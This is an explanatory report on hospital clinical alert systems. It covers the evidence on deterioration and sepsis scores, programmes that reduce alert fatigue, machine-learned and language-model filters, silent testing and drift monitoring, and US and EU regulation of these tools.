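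RWJBarnabas Health compared patients before and after it began sending EDI alerts to its response teams. Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports the results, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. Among 23,132 patients at 11 hospitals whose scores had reached 60, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. The adjusted odds correspond to a fall to about 19.8%, so differences between the patients explain some of the crude drop. Response-team activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*, and transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

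The main weakness is that the comparison depends on who reaches a score of 60, and the programme could change that. The hospitals trained their staff as part of the programme, and if nurses then measured vital signs more often, the software would have detected more brief abnormal readings in patients who weren't very ill. More of these patients would have reached 60, and the death rate in the group would have fallen even if nobody lived longer. Adjusting for how ill patients were reduces this problem but may not remove it.

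The COMPOSER study in San Diego used a similar design to test sepsis alerts at two emergency departments. It covered 6,217 patients with sepsis from January 2021 to April 2023, and nurses saw the alerts only in the last five months. The researchers used the earlier months to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. Deaths in hospital were 1.9 percentage points lower than the forecast (0.3 to 3.5), a relative drop of 17%. Staff completed the standard bundle of sepsis care for 5 more patients in 100. The forecast was based on the pandemic years, and a mild winter or a new group of doctors could have produced part of the difference.

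The best-known result for TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis score, compares patients by how quickly clinicians responded to an alert, not patients with and without alerts. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the software flagged before anyone had ordered antibiotics. Patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had an adjusted death rate 3.3 percentage points lower (1.7 to 5.1) than patients whose clinicians didn't.

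But the patients whose TREWS alerts clinicians tended to dismiss, such as those without typical symptoms, might have done worse than other patients even without the software. Adams and colleagues adjusted for severity and many other differences, but they couldn't adjust for what a doctor saw at the bedside. The study is good evidence that patients do better when clinicians recognise sepsis early, but weaker evidence that switching TREWS on causes clinicians to do so.

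### Why a weak score can help and a correct alert can fail

The EDI did worse than a paper score in the Yale comparison of deterioration scores, and at Stanford its alerts were right about one time in five. Patients at both Stanford and RWJBarnabas nevertheless did better with them. The Yale kidney alert was right nearly every time and helped nobody, on average. Accuracy is only one of the steps between a score and a better outcome:

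Patients helped = patients flagged × PPV × share of those whose care changes because of the alert × share of those whom the change helps

A less accurate alert can help more patients than a more accurate one. In an invented example, a deterioration score flags 120 patients, 24 of whom are getting worse. If staff hadn't noticed half of the 24, and early treatment keeps a quarter of those 12 out of intensive care, the alert helps 3 patients. Now suppose a kidney alert flags 120 patients, all of whom have a kidney injury. If it changes care for 5% of them and one in ten of those benefit, it helps 0.6 patients on average.

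The formula leaves out what happens to wrongly flagged patients. A nurse who checks a patient because of a false alarm may find another problem, such as pain or an overdue drug, and staff may settle a question about resuscitation in a huddle. That would help explain why a weak score can do more good than its PPV suggests. But false alarms can also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or fluids, or take staff away from someone sicker. The formula also assumes that the treatment works. Doctors have no proven treatment for most acute kidney injury, so an earlier diagnosis may give them nothing useful to do.

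If alerts save lives by changing care, the studies with the largest changes in care should have the largest falls in deaths. The table compares the figures. The death figures cover different periods, and the SCREEN figure depends on the assumption that the alerts helped only flagged patients.

| Study | Measured change in care, per 100 patients | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing kidney alert | 21 more received fluids | 2.2 more (could be chance) |
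| RWJBarnabas | 12 more had a response-team visit | 3.3 fewer, adjusted |
| SCREEN, flagged patients | 8 more received fluids within 12 hours | About 3.3 fewer, adjusted |
| COMPOSER | 5 more received the full sepsis bundle | 1.9 fewer |
| Yale kidney alert, 2021 | 4 more had a fluid drip ordered | No difference |
| Kaiser | No clear change | 3.8 fewer, adjusted |

The extra care delivered at RWJBarnabas and San Diego looks too small to explain the whole fall in deaths at either. More than one in four of the extra response-team visits at RWJBarnabas would have had to save a life, as would more than one in three of the extra completed bundles at San Diego, and few treatments in medicine work that well.

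Some of the benefit may have come from changes that nobody measured. A patient who would have had a response-team visit anyway may have had it three hours sooner, and a worried nurse may have checked on a patient twice as often. Those effects could be important, but they would have to be large to explain the benefit. More likely, part of the fall in deaths in the before-and-after studies had nothing to do with the alerts.

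### Whether the response team does the work

Hospitals that report good results often credit the staff. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the RWJBarnabas study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm", according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages to the response team. Besides the score, Kaiser's programme had response-team nurses on duty at all hours with no patients of their own, and the remote nurses checked afterwards that the ward had followed the procedure.

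Ward nurses largely ignored Duke's NEWS alerts, which may be why the alerts didn't reduce deaths. Rapid response systems that use paper scores have had lower death rates in some studies, and the Kaiser researchers describe their result as similar in size to those.

In 2014 Kollef and colleagues randomly assigned patients to have automated deterioration alerts either sent to the response team or hidden from it. Both groups had the same team available. Patients whose alerts were sent left hospital sooner, but the researchers found no difference in deaths or admissions to intensive care. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths. Still, giving skilled responders an automated score did not produce the large benefit reported in before-and-after studies.

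In a more recent trial, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) enrolled 180 patients at the University of Chicago. The patients were at higher risk of kidney injury according to a machine-learned score, but their creatinine had not yet risen enough to meet the definition of kidney injury. For half of them, a kidney specialist came to the bedside within six hours, examined the patient and advised the team on six topics, including fluids and drug doses.

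The early visits didn't help. Kidney injury developed in 42% of patients with the early visit and 36% of those with usual care, and 9.0% and 6.7%, respectively, died in hospital. Both differences could be due to chance. The patients' own doctors were less likely to follow the specialists' advice in the early group than in the usual-care group, perhaps because nothing yet seemed wrong. The threshold was also very low, and only 16 of the 180 patients were in the score's high-risk group, so most had little to gain.

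The trials with the largest falls in deaths also suggest, if their results are right, that a dedicated response team isn't necessary. In SCREEN, response-team calls were about as common with the alerts as without them (4.8% and 4.3%, adjusted odds ratio 0.96), and ward staff handled most of the response. CONCERN gave nurses and doctors an icon and left the hospitals' rules for calling the team unchanged.

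The Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial still partly supports the claim. Staff decided to assess patients far more often when the same score came with a pop-up, so a score can't help patients if staff don't notice it. Someone has to respond, but the evidence doesn't show that it must be a special team, or that any response is enough.

To separate the effect of the score from that of the response, researchers would need to compare four groups of wards, which would get the score, extra response nurses, both or neither. If the extra nurses achieved as much without the score as with it, a hospital could spend the software money on more nurses instead. The programmes at Kaiser and RWJBarnabas introduced the score and the response together, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the fall in deaths, and a hospital that buys only the score has no good reason to expect the same fall.

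## Reducing and supervising alerts after launch

An alert can help only if someone has time to respond to it, so hospitals have good reason to remove the ones that waste staff time. They also have to check that the score behind the remaining alerts still works, because patients, working habits and software change after launch.

### Reviewing alerts one by one

In early 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center had 419 rule-based alerts in its electronic health record. They appeared 488,425 times a week, including 42,982 times as pop-ups. Clinicians accepted 9.1% of the pop-ups and 1.5% of all alerts. The hospital asked its own clinicians to review the alerts in a programme called Clickbusters, which McCoy, Russo and colleagues describe in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*.

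Each volunteer takes an alert through ten steps. They read the rules that trigger it, look up how often it appears and who accepts it, and find out who built it and why. They then read a sample of charts in which clinicians overrode the alert, and write personally to the people who receive it most. After checking the clinical evidence, they consider whether the alert should exist, then list possible improvements. Clinical leaders discuss the proposal, a trained builder changes a test copy, and the team tests and releases the change and compares the counts before and after.

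To steer volunteers towards the worst alerts, the team ranked them by burden:

Burden = times the alert appeared + 10 × pop-ups that clinicians overrode

The flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times, and clinicians overrode 6,681 of the pop-ups. This gave the alerts a burden of 106,550, the 11th highest among 141 alert groups. Volunteers earned points for each alert they improved, and the top three won a "golden mouse" trophy.

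| | March to May 2020 | June to September 2020 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 8 | 20 | 24 |
| Alerts reviewed | 29 | 55 | 84 |
| Changed | 13 | 29 | 42 |
| Switched off | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Left as they were | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Fewer alerts per week | 49,026 | 22,201 | 71,227 |

The 71,227 alerts removed are about 15% of the weekly total, but 40,813 of them came from switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care management. Without that alert, the reduction is about 6%. The chronic care alert appeared almost as often as all of Vanderbilt's pop-ups combined, so it was probably mostly a passive display whose removal reduced clutter more than it reduced clicking.

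The method may also overstate the effect of the smaller changes. Many alerts appeared less often in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, so McCoy and colleagues adjusted their estimates using the alerts that nobody had changed. If the unchanged alerts fell by 20%, the researchers counted 80% of the fall in the changed alerts. This is correct for an alert that the hospital switched off. But if an edited alert also fell by 20%, from 1,000 to 800 a week, the method would attribute 160 fewer alerts a week to the edit even if the edit had done nothing.

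The programme took little staff time. Its leaders spent about 120 hours preparing it, and volunteers spent between 2 hours and more than 20. Hackensack Meridian Health has since run its own version, according to KLAS Research's *Clickbusters* (2025).

Valley Children's Healthcare in California reports a much larger reduction. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a small team that met weekly, began with the most frequent alerts and read the comments staff had typed into them. One pop-up reminded intensive care nurses to turn patients every two hours and often interrupted them before they had finished recording the last turn. The team moved the reminder to the nurses' task list and later switched off the pop-up. Over two years, alerts fell by 52% and the time clinicians spent on them fell from 143 to 65 hours a month, while the number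 of orders stayed steady.

"When an alert fires now, caregivers pay attention," said Jacqueline Crouch, the hospital's director of quality. The figures are inconclusive on this point. Time spent on alerts fell about as much as the number of alerts, so clinicians spend about as long on each remaining alert as before. More careful reading would take longer, but clearer alerts are quicker to read, so the two effects could offset each other.

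The team also switched off the alerts from its paediatric early warning score, because staff usually noticed that a child was getting worse before an alert appeared. The hospital found no evidence that staff now call for help later. This is weak reassurance, because there was no comparison group and few children on ordinary wards deteriorate, so a small rise in late calls could go unnoticed for years.

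### Letting only the most serious alerts interrupt

Hospitals can also keep an alert but stop it from interrupting clinicians. In severity tiering, the most serious alerts open a pop-up or send a page, less serious ones appear as a flag, and the least serious may not appear at all. For a risk score, this means setting one threshold for the flag and a higher one for the interruption.

In the earlier example of 1,000 ward patients, the system flagged 120, of whom 24 got worse. Suppose 12 of those 24 are among the 30 patients with the highest scores. If only these 30 trigger a pop-up, interruptions fall by three-quarters and the PPV of the pop-ups doubles to 40%. But the other 12 patients who got worse now depend on a flag without a pop-up, which staff may not notice.

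In the Vanderbilt suicide-screening trial, clinicians decided to act in 42% of visits with a pop-up and 4% of visits with only a flag. At those rates, staff would respond to about 10 of the 24 patients if every alert were a pop-up, and to 5 or 6 with tiering. Tiering would reach more of these patients than using pop-ups for every alert only if staff responded to more than 80% of the remaining pop-ups. This calculation leaves out the time tiering would save for other work.

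There is little evidence that responses improve that much. Alruwaili and colleagues found that only single-site studies had shown that tiering was feasible. They also cite a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. This fits the idea that fewer interruptions improve responses, but the nurses with the most alerts may also have had the busiest shifts or the least accurate alerts.

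### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

Reviewing every alert takes months, so hospitals also need a quick way to find the ones that have stopped working properly. Al Wahsh and colleagues plotted overrides over time for about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first six months of 2023. Eight of them were steady throughout, and the other three at least doubled in frequency.

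Managers had to look at the counts to tell the steady alerts from the rising ones, because the average override rates were nearly the same (95.0% and 95.3%, respectively).

One of the rising alerts warns staff that a patient's isolation precautions don't match the patient's infection. It began firing more often in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in its rules and no recent change to the software. The alert had become a nuisance because the hospital's practices had changed. The increase came at about the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19 and began asking staff to mask only for high-risk patients. Mayo had also designed the alert for infection-control administrators and only later turned it into a pop-up for nurses and doctors.

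Counting overrides can't reveal that an alert has stopped appearing, because nobody overrides or complains about it. Valley Children's found that its lead-screening alerts checked for procedure orders instead of laboratory values, so they missed tests done at the point of care. McCoy and colleagues describe software that detects unusual changes in how an alert performs, which could find some of these faults.

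Xie and colleagues advise managers to track response times, reasons for overriding, later harm and how alerts are distributed across staff roles, rather than rely on a single override rate. Managers would still need to read charts to detect a sustained fall in appropriate responses, which Ray and colleagues proposed as the measure of alert fatigue.

Reading clinicians' comments also takes time, which language models, the type of software behind ChatGPT, may reduce. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) describes using one to summarise override comments. In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT how to improve seven alerts that Vanderbilt's volunteers had already reviewed.

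### Filters that predict dismissals

A machine-learned filter shows or hides an alert each time it fires, whereas a review changes the alert for everyone. Developers train the filter on past alerts, using what the patient's record contained when each one fired and whether the clinician accepted it. The filter estimates how likely a clinician is to accept a new alert and hides the alert if that likelihood is too low.

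Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, trained logistic regression models to predict whether clinicians would comply with alerts advising them to cancel duplicate laboratory tests. The data came from 60,399 alerts at eight hospitals in the Partners HealthCare system in Massachusetts. Clinicians were less likely to comply if the patient's earlier result had been abnormal, which is a sensible reason to repeat a test, or if they were dealing with the patient outside a visit, such as by phone. The best model had an AUROC of 0.82.

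Baron and colleagues calculated that the filter could have removed more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests. Clinicians would have dismissed roughly nine in ten of the removed alerts anyway. If the 1,900 came from all 60,399 alerts, the filter would have removed only about 3% of them. The share would be larger if they came only from data kept aside for testing, which is how researchers usually test a model.

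If the filter hides a useful alert of this kind, the patient has one unnecessary blood test, but hiding a sepsis alert could cause far more harm. The filter also treats a dismissal as evidence that the alert was useless, so it learns clinicians' mistakes along with their good judgments.

In the records from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis score, a filter that copied the clinicians perfectly would hide 56% of the alerts, including those for 28% of the septic patients the software had flagged. It would more often hide alerts for younger septic patients and those without typical symptoms, whose sepsis is hard to recognise.

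The mistake would then be hard to detect. Clinicians can't accept an alert they never see, so the next round of training data would contain no sign that hiding it was wrong. A hospital can reduce the danger by still showing a random sample of the alerts the filter would hide, by exempting the most serious alerts, and by training the model on whether each alert was correct instead of whether a clinician followed it. The model also shouldn't rely heavily on each clinician's past behaviour, because a doctor who dismisses everything would then see the fewest alerts.

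Vaccination reminders carry less risk. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues used a filter at New York University to reduce low-value reminders about shingles vaccination (*Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, 2020).

*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford model that avoids this problem by predicting the patient's next test result rather than what the doctor will click next. When the model predicts that a repeat blood count will show little change, the software discourages the test. A randomised pilot covered 9,270 admissions to eight units at two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 in the comparison group, a 15% reduction. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they tracked, though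 the pilot may have been too small to detect a rare harm.

Acharya, Liang and colleagues report in *Impact of a Machine Learning Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering* that clinicians repeated the test after 49% of displayed alerts, compared with 66% of alerts that ran silently in the comparison group. That is about one test avoided for every six displayed alerts.

### Language models that read the chart first

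Most risk scores use numbers and codes, and leave out what doctors and nurses write in their notes. A language model can read the notes and may find that they already explain a patient's fast pulse.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego combined this idea with COMPOSER, the hospital's existing sepsis score. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) explains that the language model considers other possible diagnoses, with the aim of reducing false alarms without missing more sepsis. The researchers ran the system on live data from two emergency departments in silent mode, so it did not affect care. Two physicians reviewed the charts of apparent false alarms to check whether there was reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alert would have appeared. Both reviewers and the physician who settled their disagreements were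 co-authors of the study.

Newer systems give the language model tools and a memory so that it can follow a patient for days. In *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested one called ICUGuardian by replaying recorded intensive care stays hour by hour. At each of 7,742 points, the system had to decide, using only the data recorded by then, whether to send an alert. One task was to predict 61 occasions when doctors started a major treatment, such as mechanical ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure.

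| System | Treatments predicted | Alerts | Alerts per treatment predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICUGuardian, using the Qwen3.5 model | 78.7% | 271 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 with basic note-keeping | 54.1% | About 480 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.5 with basic note-keeping | 41.0% | 876 | 35.0 |

The first and last rows use the same language model, so the difference comes from the software around it. ICUGuardian keeps a structured record of the patient's course and of its earlier alerts. A fixed rule, not the language model, holds back repeat alerts about a problem unless it gets worse or comes back. An ordinary lockout would suppress those alerts too. On a separate task, detecting organ dysfunction that involves several measurements, ICUGuardian caught 71.4% of events with 2.6 alerts for each, while simple threshold rules with a 12-hour lockout caught 69.7% with 5.9 alerts for each.

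Yang and colleagues' counts for all three tasks would still add up to about 2.6 alerts per patient per day if the alerts don't overlap, or about 50 a day in a 20-bed unit.

The replay also measures agreement with what doctors did, so an early warning would count as a false alarm if the patient needed the treatment but never received it. To check the timing, three intensive care physicians reviewed 46 alerts without knowing which times came from the software. They judged 82.6% of the alert times appropriate, and the alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment. A replay can't show whether busy staff would have acted on the alerts.

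At Stanford, a language model has screened records for infections after surgery, a monitoring task that infection-prevention staff otherwise do by hand. *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record* (Miranti, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found every infection and reduced manual screening by 66%, but wrongly flagged about 31% of the patients without an infection. None of these three studies used a language model to alert the treating clinicians, so they don't show whether such models make bedside alerts safer or more useful.

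### Testing the score silently before launch

Silent mode is useful for any score because old records are more complete than live ones. The San Diego researchers note that clinical notes may be unfinished or missing when the software needs them. During a silent run, a hospital can check that every input arrives, see which flagged patients get worse, and count how many alerts each team would have received per shift. Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model produced the most alerts immediately after admission at all four health systems, so a daily average would understate how many alerts admitting staff receive.

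The run must last until the software has flagged enough patients to measure its PPV reliably. If the true PPV is 20% and the software flags 60 patients, the measured PPV could easily fall between 10% and 30% by chance. With 600 flagged patients, the range narrows to about 17% to 23%. A small hospital may therefore need a year to find out whether its score performs as well as the vendor reports.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a silent test of the updated ESM in which the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. The model had a positive net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms are given little weight. A hospital with these results could use the score to prompt a quick bedside check, but not as a reason to start treatment, and it still would not know whether the checks helped patients.

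### Watching for drift and changing the threshold

Drift is a gradual or sudden loss of accuracy caused by changes in patients, staff practice or data. To detect it, a hospital can repeat its measurements every month. The share of patients flagged and the share with each input missing are available immediately and often reveal technical faults. For example, the number of alerts can jump overnight if a laboratory changes the units of a test. PPV, sensitivity and calibration take longer to measure because they depend on patient outcomes. A jump in alerts can also reflect a real rise in illness, such as a flu outbreak, so a change in the monthly figures shows only that someone should look into the cause.

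Someone must then have the authority to change the threshold. Epic lets each health system set the ESM's threshold. Hospitals have committees that make decisions about alerts, and Mayo's clinical decision support subcommittee rules on requests for new interruptive alerts. Staff who propose an alert there have traditionally had to report on its effects within three months, and the subcommittee has since added dashboards for longer monitoring. Vanderbilt's informatics team reviews each alert once or twice a year. Clickbusters volunteers could propose changes, but these still needed the hospital's usual approval.

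The same kind of committee should review any threshold change, because it changes the workload of people who may not have asked for it. The most useful figures are the number of patients between the old and new thresholds, how many of them got worse, and how many extra alerts each team would receive. The committee should also record the date of each change, or later staff may mistake its effects for drift.

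### How a successful alert distorts its own evaluation

An effective alert changes the outcomes used to judge it, but drift checks assume that it doesn't. In the example of 1,000 patients, 40 would get worse without alerts, and the system flags 120 patients, including 24 of the 40. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent 6 of those 24 from getting worse, only 18 of the flagged patients will get worse.

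| | Without the alert's effect | As measured after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who got worse | 24 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| PPV | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 24 of 40 (60%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |

The score is as accurate as before and has helped six patients, but it looks worse on both measures. Retraining the model on these data makes the problem worse, because the model learns that patients with such readings often do well and gives later patients with similar readings lower scores. Those patients may then get no alert and no early treatment.

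If the outcome is something staff decide, such as a transfer to intensive care, the error can go the other way, because an alert can prompt the transfer it predicted.

The clearest solution is to withhold the alert from a random group of flagged patients, as Stanford did in the blood count pilot, and measure accuracy in that group. But measuring a PPV of 20% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 flagged patients without alerts. Stanford's deterioration alerts flagged 313 hospital stays in about the first year on two units. At that rate, reaching 250 patients would take eight years if a tenth of the alerts were withheld, and about 19 months if half were. Staff who believe the alerts save lives may also object to withholding them.

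A hospital can instead compare patients just above and just below the threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did, or compare current results with those from the silent run. Comparisons with the silent run become less reliable as time passes and other things change.

### When the FDA treats a score as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version issued on January 29, explains how the agency applies four criteria. Software must meet all four to be excluded:

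1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results.
3. It supports or offers recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

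Vital signs that nurses measure at intervals generally don't count as a pattern, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor do. An ordinary deterioration score could therefore meet the first criterion. It is more likely to fail the fourth, because the FDA considers that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision probably won't have time to review the software's reasoning. The agency also says that urgency increases automation bias.

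The time horizon matters in the guidance's examples. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary clinical data, or for software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant. But the cardiovascular software is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and so is software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and is meant to guide immediate escalation. By these examples, a deterioration score that pages a response team looks like a device, whoever made it. Warnings about drug interactions, drug allergies and duplicate tests are on the FDA's list of functions that can be excluded.

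FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this version is not entirely clear about time-critical software. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of the wording that made such software automatically fail the third criterion, but left it in at least one place.

The FDA has cleared at least two scores of this kind. It cleared eCART, the commercial deterioration score that did best in the Yale comparison, on June 21, 2024. The Polsky Center (2024), the University of Chicago's centre for entrepreneurship, reports that the cleared version uses nearly 100 variables and directs staff to care instructions. Innolitics' *K233253*, a summary of the FDA's record, lists tests on 1,769,461 past admissions and a prospective test on 205,946 more, in which the AUROC for death was 0.913. Bayesian Health (2026) announced on May 12, 2026 that the FDA had cleared its sepsis software, which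 it called the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared.

Both received 510(k) clearance, which means the FDA considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. To get this clearance, a company does not have to show in a trial that fewer patients die.

After the FDA clears a risk score, the manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has approved a plan for such changes in advance. Innolitics found no such plan in the FDA's letter about eCART, so eCART's maker may have to apply again before releasing a retrained model.

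### What vendors must disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a separate, voluntary US certification programme for health record software. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). This list, often called a model card, includes who developed and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

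ONC's final rule of October 26, 2026 ends the model card requirements, as ONC had proposed, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC had also proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives reducing the burden on developers as a main purpose of the rule. The rule was published on October 28 and takes effect on December 27, with some parts following on January 1, 2027, so the model card requirements still formally applied in early December.

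Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, but small hospitals have less power to insist on it than large ones. The change also makes local testing more important.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 counts software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease in individual patients as a medical device, and it has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four main risk classes. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. A hospital that builds a score for its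 own patients can avoid most of these requirements under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes machine-learned scores that need this independent assessment as high-risk and adds duties for them. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the software so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use them must assign trained staff to oversee the software and must monitor how it performs. The Act set August 2027 as the start date for these duties in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028.
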